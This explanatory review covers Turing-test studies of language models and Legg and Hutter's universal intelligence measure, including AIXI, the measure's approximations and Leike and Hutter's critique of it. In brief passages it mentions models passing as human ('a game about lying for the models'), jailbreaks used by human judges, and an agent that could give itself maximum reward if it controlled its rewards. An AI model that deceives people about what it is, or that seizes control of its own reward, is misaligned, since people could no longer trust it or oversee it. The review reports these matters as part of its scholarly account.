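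None of these experiments used judges who were experts in detecting AI. Among Jones and Bergen's participants, people who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them, but this is a poor substitute for testing specialists. Some results suggest that skill would help. Jailbreaks were among the most effective strategies in San Diego, and the Finnish judges did best when they relied on the known strengths and weaknesses of language models. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes finding the best human judges in a first round and then testing machines only against them.

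Judges who know the person being imitated may have another kind of advantage. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers often preferred a model's replies to the real replies of the person it was imitating, while seven acquaintances picked the real ones most often. For *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and others built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had that author's friends and colleagues talk to both the system and the author. These judges chose the real author in 13 of 20 games, which is too few to distinguish from guessing.

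### How researchers responded

The pass persuaded few of these researchers that the models were intelligent. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," Bergen said in the university's announcement. He added that the models won by making human mistakes, not by displaying knowledge. Temtsin and colleagues, writing shortly before the San Diego preprint appeared, denied that any model had passed a rigorous test and called recent claims "extravagant". Rahimov and colleagues, however, argued that the test "remains an important and effective method for evaluating AI" if researchers keep making it harder. They also argued that a machine that stayed indistinguishable from a human through long and varied interactions would provide robust evidence of human-level intelligence.

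Others wanted to drop the test. In October 2025, scientists, philosophers and historians met at the Royal Society to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that they agreed the test had become "an unhelpful distraction". In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, the science writer Philip Ball described their judgment as fairly unanimous. Wolsky's *AI language models killed the Turing test*, a summary of a report in Nature, said participants thought it better to ask what AI can do safely and usefully.

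The strictest Turing test still to come is the one in Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which has $20,000 at stake. Three judges will each interview the computer for two hours and each of three humans for two hours, a total of 24 hours. The rules, quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, are far closer to the unrestricted questioning that Newman had in mind in 1952 than those of any test a language model has passed so far. Forecasters on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, a page that Barnett (2020) opened, have put the chance of a pass at 85%.

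Researchers have found other uses for the imitation game. Segersven and Henttonen treat it as a test of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations into a benchmark for AI judges. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests on tasks including conversation, image captioning and colour estimation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) moved the test from typing to speech, and its human judges were right about 73% of the time. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and warns that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human.

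## How does Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure work?

The Turing test depends on human judges and what they expect of people. Legg and Hutter objected that it "tells us almost nothing about what intelligence actually is" and looked for a definition that sets no human standard. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) first presented the idea in two pages. Their 2007 paper gives the full argument, starting from an informal definition and turning each part of it into mathematics.

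### From psychologists' definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter looked for common features in ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists. W. F. Dearborn called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". W. V. Bingham defined it as an organism's ability to solve new problems. Robert Sternberg described it as skill in achieving whatever you want in life.

In each definition, an individual deals with something outside itself. Words such as "profit" and "achieve" imply that the individual has a goal, and the emphasis on learning and new problems implies that it doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

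Legg and Hutter had picked the ten definitions because they thought them similar, so the agreement among them is weak evidence that psychologists in general agree. They also compared their own definition with other kinds, including a statement signed by 52 experts that lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter replied that anyone who lacked these abilities would do worse in many environments, so their definition covers the abilities indirectly. They saw intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and thought a machine might achieve the same effect with abilities that humans don't have. In an interview with Fievet (2005), in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, Legg called human intelligence "a specific case" of a more global concept.

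### Agents, environments and rewards

To make the sentence exact, Legg and Hutter borrowed a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation (whatever the agent can sense) and a reward (a number between 0 and 1). The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

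Rewards let a tester set any goal for any agent. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would be useless for an agent without language. Dog trainers use treats for the same reason. The drawback, familiar from animal research, is that a tester can't tell from a low score whether the agent can't do the task or hasn't yet worked out what the task is.

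Legg and Hutter's example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is either a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin landed heads 80% of the time, two heads would come up in 64% of rounds, and an intelligent player would notice and change its guess.

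In the formal version, π (pi) stands for the agent and μ (mu) for the environment. Given everything that has happened so far, π gives the probability of each possible next action, and μ gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The framework doesn't restrict how the agent works internally, so π can describe a computer program or a person pressing buttons.

### Adding up the rewards

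An agent's success in one environment should depend on the total reward it collects, but the total depends on when one stops counting. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has earned 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at round 640 and leads after that.

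Researchers usually handle this by discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by a fixed number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each round of delay. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten rounds away and 0.004 a hundred rounds away. An agent with this γ effectively plans about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter objected that some tasks need more foresight than any fixed γ allows. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and each choice of γ would produce a different one.

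They considered a discount that lets an agent look further ahead as it gets older, but settled on a simpler rule, which admits only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The agent's value in an environment is then the total reward it can expect:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

where r₁ is the reward in the first round, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on, and E means the average over everything that might happen.

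The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it can pay a dollar a round forever. It would satisfy the rule if a correct guess paid 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guessed one head would then have a value of 0.5, and an agent that always guessed two heads would have a value of 0.25.

The cap removes γ from the formula, but each environment now has its own reward schedule, so early rewards may still count for more than late ones. In the modified game, half of the available reward comes in the first round, so an agent that learned slowly would do badly however well it eventually played. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, again treats discounting as a choice, because there is no uniquely correct way to trade rewards now against rewards later.

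Legg and Hutter's measure requires an agent's rewards to stay below a cap of 1, and some people objected that nothing in the real universe enforces such a cap. Legg and Hutter answered that rewards don't come from the universe itself. In humans, something internal interprets events as good or bad, as when touching a hot object causes pain. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, and the cap would apply to that system. They didn't want to put the goal system inside the agent, because an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum.

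### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter took "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment that a computer program could simulate, provided it stays within the cap. They wanted the range to be as broad as possible because flexibility is one of the main differences between people and specialised machines. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it.

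These environments can involve chance, since a program can specify the probabilities of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result. Legg and Hutter left out environments that no computer could simulate because some of them have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in those. They thought this was a minor restriction, because a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics.

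There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by considering the agent's own problem. An agent never knows for certain which environment it is in, because many environments could have produced what it has seen so far. The usual advice in this situation is to follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

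Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. A test may ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, and the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. Test designers mark 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

Following Occam's razor doesn't guarantee success. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. You get the note only if you answer yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player would be answering yes every time, but the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter concluded that a measure of intelligence should reward correct use of the razor on average, even if it sometimes leads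 to disaster. They therefore gave simpler environments more weight.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't follow that success in a simple world should count for more than success in a complicated one. A hospital buying a robot would probably care more about how it copes with complicated situations. As a partial remedy, Legg and Hutter suggest measuring an environment's complexity relative to background knowledge such as the text of Wikipedia. Environments that resemble our world would then have shorter descriptions and so more weight.

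### The formula and a small example

Legg and Hutter measure an environment's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter think halving is natural because each bit has two possible values. The weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1.

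Multiplying the agent's value in each environment by that environment's weight, and adding up the results, gives its universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter Υ (upsilon):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments that obey the cap. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A generalist does fairly well in all of them. A specialist earns the maximum reward in the most complex one and very little in the others.

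| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The generalist's score is 0.6/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.241. The specialist's is 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1.0/32, or about 0.069. The specialist's perfect performance in the 5-bit environment adds only 0.031 to its score, about a fifth of the 0.15 that the generalist gains by earning 0.6 in the simplest environment.

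However, the formula doesn't always favour generalists. Another specialist that earned 1.0 in the 2-bit environment and 0.1 in the other two would score about 0.266 and beat the generalist, although it would lose if all three environments had equal weight. No single environment is likely to matter so much in the full set. But according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

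### Why the weight depends on complexity and not difficulty

The weights don't depend on how difficult an environment is, which may seem odd because people often think of intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. Legg and Hutter point out that a complex environment can be easy. They imagine one with intricate relationships between what the agent does and what it sees, but where the reward is always the maximum. An agent could hardly predict what would happen next, yet it would do perfectly even if it did nothing. A simple environment can also be hard, as with the board game Go, whose rules fit in a short program but which is difficult to play well.

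Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. An environment's complexity depends on all of it, including parts that don't affect the reward. Occam's razor applies to explanations of everything the agent has observed, so they had to weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty to follow it. An easy environment and a hard one therefore get the same weight if their shortest programs have the same length.

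### How Legg and Hutter rank simple agents

Legg and Hutter tested the definition by asking whether it ranks some familiar kinds of agent sensibly. They did this by argument, without calculating any scores.

An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. It still gets some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. Only an agent that tried to avoid reward would score lower. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) adds that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because an agent that is expert at avoiding reward would be expert at collecting it if the rewards were reversed.

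Deep Blue also scores very low. It has a high value in the chess environment, but this is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others.

A basic learning program scores higher than both. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action that has brought the most reward after the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it can learn simple patterns in many environments.

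Legg and Hutter then improve this learner in two steps. In one environment, the agent can go up or down and earns a reward only when it does the opposite of what it did last time. The basic learner misses this pattern because its table leaves out its previous action. A learner that remembers the last two rounds can discover it.

The other environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward. Climbing gives none, but sliding down in the next round gives sixteen times the reward for resting in that round. Both learners consider only the next reward, so they stay at the bottom unless they climb at random. A learner that adds up the next two expected rewards will climb deliberately. Legg and Hutter conclude that each improvement raises the agent's universal intelligence.

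This ranking agrees with common sense, but the reasoning is loose. A learner with a longer memory has a larger table to fill, so it may learn more slowly, and the rewards in both of these environments halve every round, so the early rounds matter most. Legg and Hutter say only that the improved agents do better "in general", and they admit that it is usually hard to rank more complicated agents by theory. They couldn't place humans on the scale. People would do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter thought some learning programs might score about as well as people.

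### AIXI

AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had already designed, achieves the highest possible score. It begins by using the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as the probabilities of every computable environment it might be in, and updates them after each observation by the ordinary rules of probability. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

In the example with three environments, the weights are in the ratio 8 : 4 : 1, so AIXI would start with probabilities of about 62%, 31% and 8%. If it then observed something impossible in the 2-bit environment and equally likely in the other two, their probabilities would become 80% and 20%. It would explore when it expected the information to increase its later reward, and stop when it had enough information.

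AIXI scores highest by construction. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, show that Υ equals the reward an agent can expect in a single environment that mixes all the others according to their weights. AIXI always chooses the action that maximises this expected reward, so no agent can score higher. Υ is itself derived from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter based on the equations for AIXI. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that either AIXI or the measure captures intelligence.

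In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) suggested that one could regard AIXI as "optimal by construction", just as statisticians often choose starting probabilities for a gambling problem and call the strategy that maximises expected winnings optimal. He firmly believed that his ranking captured the intuitive meaning of intelligence, but he did not claim to have proved it.

Hutter proved that no agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. But AIXI is not the best agent in each individual environment. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess.

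Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every environment. Hutter also designed a computable version. By an adapted form of his ranking, it is more intelligent than any other agent with a program of at most l bits and computing time limited to t. It needs computing time of the order of t × 2^l, so even if l were only 100 bits, it would take about 10³⁰ times as long as the agents it outperforms. Genewein and colleagues also note that AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. It therefore can't represent a world that contains another AIXI, or understand itself as part of its world.

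They also warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning method that starts with no data, so a fair comparison would be with a language model's design and training procedure together, judged by how much reward they collect over a lifetime. Alternatively, one could give AIXI the same training data as the model.

### The properties Legg and Hutter claimed

Legg and Hutter (2007) rated their measure and ten rivals on twelve desirable properties. The table shows how four of them did.

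| Proposal | Yes | Debatable | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Text compression | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| C-Test | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Universal intelligence | 11 | 0 | 1 |

Legg and Hutter considered universal intelligence general because it includes every computable environment, formal because it is an equation, and objective because it needs no judges. They also called it "in no way anthropocentric", since it rests on computation and not on the abilities that people happen to value. The only criterion on which they rated it "no" was being practical. They had chosen the criteria themselves, and they conceded that some of the ratings were debatable. The claim of objectivity also needs qualifying because, as they noted elsewhere in the paper, changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

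Matt Mahoney's text compression test measures how far a program can shrink a body of text. A program that can predict the next letter needs less space to store it, so good compression requires knowledge of language and of the world. At the time, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, and people could manage about 1. Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. They added that a young child knows a lot about dealing with the world, but little of that knowledge would help compress an encyclopedia.

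The C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, is the measure most similar to universal intelligence. Test-takers supply missing letters in sequences such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m, and each question is graded by the complexity of its pattern. In place of Kolmogorov complexity, the test uses a computable measure that also accounts for a program's running time. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable test, and people had already taken the C-Test with plausible results. Their main criticism was that its questions are fixed and don't respond to what the test-taker does, while success in the real world, they wrote, requires being "more than an insightful spectator".

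Legg and Hutter rejected giving machines a collection of human IQ tests. Psychologists can assume that a person who does well on such a test has more than special-purpose tricks for answering its questions, but a computer program might have only those tricks and be almost useless at anything else.

Block's lookup table raises a similar worry about universal intelligence, which also depends only on behaviour. Legg and Hutter accepted this and said that they didn't care how an agent worked inside. An agent with a very high score could solve a huge range of problems, even if it used an absurdly large table. They took the same view of consciousness and understanding, which matter to the score only if they affect performance. The definition is consistent, but it won't satisfy anyone who agrees with Block.

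Computing resources don't affect the score either. Legg and Hutter argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They agreed that efficiency matters in building AI systems, but they left it out of the definition.

When Legg and Hutter presented the work at conferences, the most common criticism was that it was obviously wrong. One of them chased a critic out of the building and down the street to ask why, but never got a clear answer. The next most common criticism was that it was obviously right and everyone already knew it, because it only added Occam's razor to reinforcement learning. Legg and Hutter agreed that the equation follows fairly easily if one accepts that framework, but said that nobody had combined these ideas before or argued that the result should be called intelligence.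 They left building a workable test to future research.

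## Can universal intelligence be measured, and does it rank agents sensibly?

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because Υ depends on Kolmogorov complexity and covers infinitely many environments, each of which can run forever. *A clarification of misconceptions, myths and desired status of artificial intelligence* (Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer, 2020) also calls the formula "rather cumbersome and unintuitive". Legg and Hutter had expected testers to use approximations, and by 2011 two research groups had built some.

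### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, created environments by writing programs at random, one symbol after another, until the symbol that ends a program came up. Any particular long program is less likely to appear than a short one, so simple environments turn up more often without anyone having to work out their complexity. The estimate is then a plain average:

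Υ̂(π) = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

where N is the number of sampled programs and V₁ is the reward that agent π collected from the first of them. Legg and Veness called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The method saves a great deal of work. For the C-Test, Hernández-Orallo's earlier test of letter sequences, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

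Legg and Veness wrote the programs in BF, a tiny language by Urban Müller that makes it easy to generate valid programs at random. Its eight symbols move a pointer along a row of cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, read an input, write an output, and begin or end a loop. They added a ninth symbol that writes a random number, so environments could involve chance. In each round, the program can read the agent's actions and writes two numbers. The first becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the second becomes the observation. For example, the program ",.." reads the agent's latest action and writes it twice, so the agent does best by always choosing the action with the highest number.

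Some random programs never stop, so Legg and Veness discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. About 90% stayed within the limit. Legg and Veness also had no way to tell whether a program would exceed Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, so they dropped the cap and gave each agent a fixed number of rounds. One bit in each program determined whether the sign of its rewards was reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

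Average scores over random programs also converge slowly. Legg and Veness ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, to cancel out some of the luck. They also sampled more heavily from the kinds of program whose results varied most, which made the test roughly four times faster.

They compared five reinforcement-learning programs and a random agent. The table lists all six from lowest to highest score after runs of 100,000 rounds.

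| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action at random |
| Freq | Prefers the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the long-term value of each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Works like Q(0), but also credits earlier actions for a later reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

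This is the order Legg and Veness expected. In shorter runs MC-AIXI ranked lower, apparently because it learns slowly, but the order of the other agents didn't change. The results changed little when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols a cell could hold, swapped the order of reward and observation, or allowed programs more computing steps. MC-AIXI's score also rose steadily as it simulated more futures before each action.

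The experiment shows that Υ can be turned into a working test, but it is weaker evidence that the test measures intelligence. Legg and Veness searched for the settings that gave each agent its best score. Hutter and Legg had designed HLQ(λ), and Veness, Hutter and others had designed MC-AIXI, so the two best agents came from the same small group of researchers as the test. All the variations also used the same basic language. Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had only "one data point" on whether a natural reference machine gives sensible results, though they were somewhat encouraged that BF was the first one they had tried.

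### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already designed a different kind of test in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). They wanted one procedure for apes, people and programs of any speed and ability. They also wanted an "anytime" test, which a tester could stop at any moment and still have a usable score, with more accurate scores the longer it ran.

The test begins with the simplest environment and gives the agent perhaps a microsecond in it. The next environment is more complex if the agent earns a positive reward and simpler if the reward is negative. Each environment also allows more time than the last. A person would have no time to act at first, but the sessions would soon last seconds and then minutes. The test never repeats an environment, since an agent could otherwise memorise the answers.

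Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allowed only environments in which a random agent would average zero reward. They also required that the agent always be able to influence its rewards, which rules out environments like Hutter's heaven and hell, where only the first action matters. Rewards run from −1 to 1, but a low reward need not be a punishment. For example, an ape might get no fruit for the lowest rewards, one piece for intermediate ones and two for the highest.

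They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable quantity, the length of an environment's program plus the logarithm of its longest response time. An environment with a short program that takes hours to respond therefore no longer counts as simple.

Much of the test's design is meant to prevent cheating. An agent could do well in an easy environment, fail slightly in a harder one, and return to the easy ones for more reward. The test therefore changes the complexity in proportion to the reward, so an agent can move back down only by taking losses that lower its score. An agent could also act quickly at random until it was ahead and then do nothing, so the longer the agent sits idle, the more of its recent rewards the score excludes.

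### People against Q-learning

The first comparison with people used a much simpler version of the test. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tested 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. They compared their results with those of Q-learning, a standard algorithm from the same family as Q(0) in Legg and Veness's experiment.

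Each player moved between a handful of connected cells, which human players saw as coloured squares on a screen. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved through the same cells, both repeating one fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones, but the player couldn't tell from their symbols which was which. To do well, a player had to identify Good, work out the pattern and arrive in the right cell at the right time.

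A test consisted of seven such environments, each with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves. The full test had 350 moves and took a person about 20 minutes. Q-learning was run separately on the same environments.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per move | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity of the pattern | −0.257 | −0.444 |

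Q-learning did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Both did worse when Good and Evil followed a more complex pattern, so the scores did reflect the difficulty of the task. Neither came close to mastering the task. In *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), an agent that could see Good's next move averaged about 0.83 in one eight-cell environment. Q-learning reached about 0.625 there, but it had 10,000 moves to learn in.

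The result was awkward because the test was meant to measure people and machines on a single scale. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and it cannot do the work of a doctoral student. Twenty people are too few to detect a small difference between humans and Q-learning, but a test of general intelligence should have shown a large one.

Some features of the experiment favoured the algorithm. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, with 1,000 practice sessions for each, and used the best. The patterns of movement were also random sequences, which Legg and Veness suspected suit algorithms better than people. But a longer test might not have helped the people, who found some of the complex patterns very difficult. Q-learning would probably have gained more from it, because it needs many moves to learn.

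Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly blame the choice of environments. Weights that favour simple programs make rich interaction very rare, so people get little chance to use language, knowledge or an understanding of others. They wanted environments that reward social skills and let a player build on what it has learned. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) then had several learning algorithms cooperate and compete. But adding other players does not by itself make a test fairer to intelligent agents. When Insa-Cabrera put several agents into the Good and Evil game together, Q-learning did worse because it treated the others' irrelevant positions as information it had to learn about.

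A supporter of Υ could accept the result, since Legg and Hutter had allowed that people might score no better than some learning programs. But universal intelligence would then differ from what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence", which counts against it by Carnap's criterion of similarity. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) accepts that the test could be given to any kind of subject, but concludes that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

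### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The earlier three-environment example shows how much Υ can depend on the choice of reference machine. On the original machine, the generalist scored about 0.241 and the specialist about 0.069.

Now suppose that someone picks a different universal machine, on which the first environment takes 5 bits to describe instead of 2, and the third takes 2 bits instead of 5. The agents behave exactly as before and collect the same rewards. Only the weights change:

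- Generalist: 0.6/32 + 0.6/8 + 0.5/4 ≈ 0.219
- Specialist: 0.1/32 + 0.1/8 + 1.0/4 ≈ 0.266

The specialist is now the more intelligent agent. Neither machine is wrong, and the definition doesn't say which to use.

The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this reversal. If complexities on the two machines differ by at most c bits, the theorem guarantees only that an agent's score changes by at most a factor of 2ᶜ. In the example c is 3, and a factor of 8 is enough to reverse the ranking. With 100 bits, a modest difference by Kolmogorov's estimate, the factor is about 10³⁰, which is too large to be a useful bound on a score between 0 and 1.

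The constant does limited harm when a program only has to predict a sequence. A predictor with a badly chosen machine makes extra mistakes, but it sees the right answer after each prediction, and the theorem limits how many extra mistakes it makes. An agent that has to act, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it starts out assuming that some action is disastrous, it may never try that action and so never learn otherwise.

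### What Leike and Hutter proved

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter turned this worry into theorems. They used a version of Υ with discounted rewards and a slightly larger set of environments. They showed that the following holds for any margin ε above zero, however small:

- For every choice of reference machine for the measure, there is another machine such that an AIXI that uses it scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
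- For every AIXI, there is a reference machine for the measure that gives this AIXI a score of at most ε, although the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For every agent that a computer can run, there is a reference machine that puts this agent within ε of the best possible score.

The last result applies even to an agent that does nothing.

The proofs rely mainly on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. Suppose the dogma is to do nothing. They describe an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. To make the agent obey whenever it expects more than ε = 0.01 from obeying, they give this environment 100 times the weight of the usual mixture. An AIXI with these weights values disobedience at no more than about 0.0099, so it does nothing as long as obeying looks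 better than 0.01. It never discovers that the threat of zero reward is empty, because the threatening environment and the usual mixture produce the same observations while it obeys.

The second result has an even simpler proof. The choice of AIXI's machine determines its first action. One can therefore describe an environment in which that action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven, and then give this environment nearly all the weight.

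If agents have a limited lifetime, there is even a machine that gives all of them the same score. On this machine, every program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. All possible strings are equally likely, so on average the agent's actions make no difference.

Hutter had proved that no agent can match AIXI in every environment and beat it in at least one. Leike and Hutter also showed that the same is true of every agent, including the worst, so the result does not distinguish AIXI. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second where their actions first differ, and another does the reverse, so neither agent can do at least as well as the other in every environment.

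"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine. Hutter was criticising his own work, so hostility or misunderstanding can't explain the conclusion.

### Whether a natural machine would solve the problem

The theorems prove that bad reference machines exist, but they don't show that anyone would choose one. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. Legg and Hutter expected switching between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and they suggested limiting the machine's complexity. Legg and Veness added that a very powerful agent would score well on any machine if it could practise on sample environments before the test. Practice would give the agent evidence that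 a dogmatic AIXI never gets.

Defining "natural" has turned out to be hard. Markus Müller tried to define it by having universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looking for the machines that would come up most often in the long run. According to Leike and Hutter, he found that the process has no stable long-run distribution. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. This requirement also doesn't rule out every bad machine. With ε = 0.01, a 7-bit translator is enough to run the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one. The reverse translator has to describe the dogma, but a dogma such as "do nothing" has a short description.

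In practice, the tester's choice of machine also determines what is tested. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling LISP would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. A more elaborate machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that the weights roughly matched the real-world problems an agent would meet. This may be the most useful choice, but it gives up the neutrality that Legg and Hutter wanted and Chollet later argued against.

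Critics also cited the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that all methods do equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. Legg and Hutter replied correctly that the theorem doesn't apply, because Υ weights environments unequally. But if agents can differ in universal intelligence only because the weights are unequal, their ranking depends heavily on who chooses the weights and how.

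### Simple environments, computing costs and rewards

Even if researchers agreed on a reference machine, very simple environments could dominate the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight. An agent that excelled at complex tasks but was careless with trivial ones would score badly. Many of the simplest environments also can't be used to distinguish between agents, because, for example, they always give the same reward.

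Bill Hibbard proposed excluding every environment below a set level of complexity, which would also make the choice of reference machine matter less. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replied that nobody knows where to set the level, and that a test without easy questions can't measure weak agents. Complex environments also aren't always hard. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe one that is trivial unless the agent begins with one particular sequence of actions. With two possible actions and a sequence of 20, a random agent has less than one chance in a million of reaching the difficult part. They proposed a test that adjusts its level of complexity to each agent.

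The problem was milder in Legg and Veness's experiment than the 95% figure suggests. Just under 40% of their programs had ten symbols or fewer, and many had more than 20. By 30 symbols, Legg and Veness often could not tell what a program was doing. But this again depends on the language, and a long program can still produce a simple environment.

Others object that Υ ignores how much computation an agent uses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argued that if time doesn't matter, exhaustive search counts as intelligent, and building an intelligent machine looks much easier than it is. Legg and Hutter replied that efficiency is separate from intelligence. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes scores hard to compare in practice. MC-AIXI scored higher when it simulated more futures, so an agent's rank depends partly on how much computing power it is given. The anytime test avoids this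 by limiting the agent's time, but it mixes speed and ability in one number.

The definition also requires someone to express every goal as a reward. Legg and Veness thought this was possible for practically any problem, "from playing a game of chess to writing an award-winning novel". A program that rewards winning at chess is easy to write, but rewarding a good novel would require a program that can recognise one, and a test that samples short random programs would practically never produce such a program. Rewards are convenient for comparing very different agents, but the goals that people care about most are often the hardest to express as rewards.

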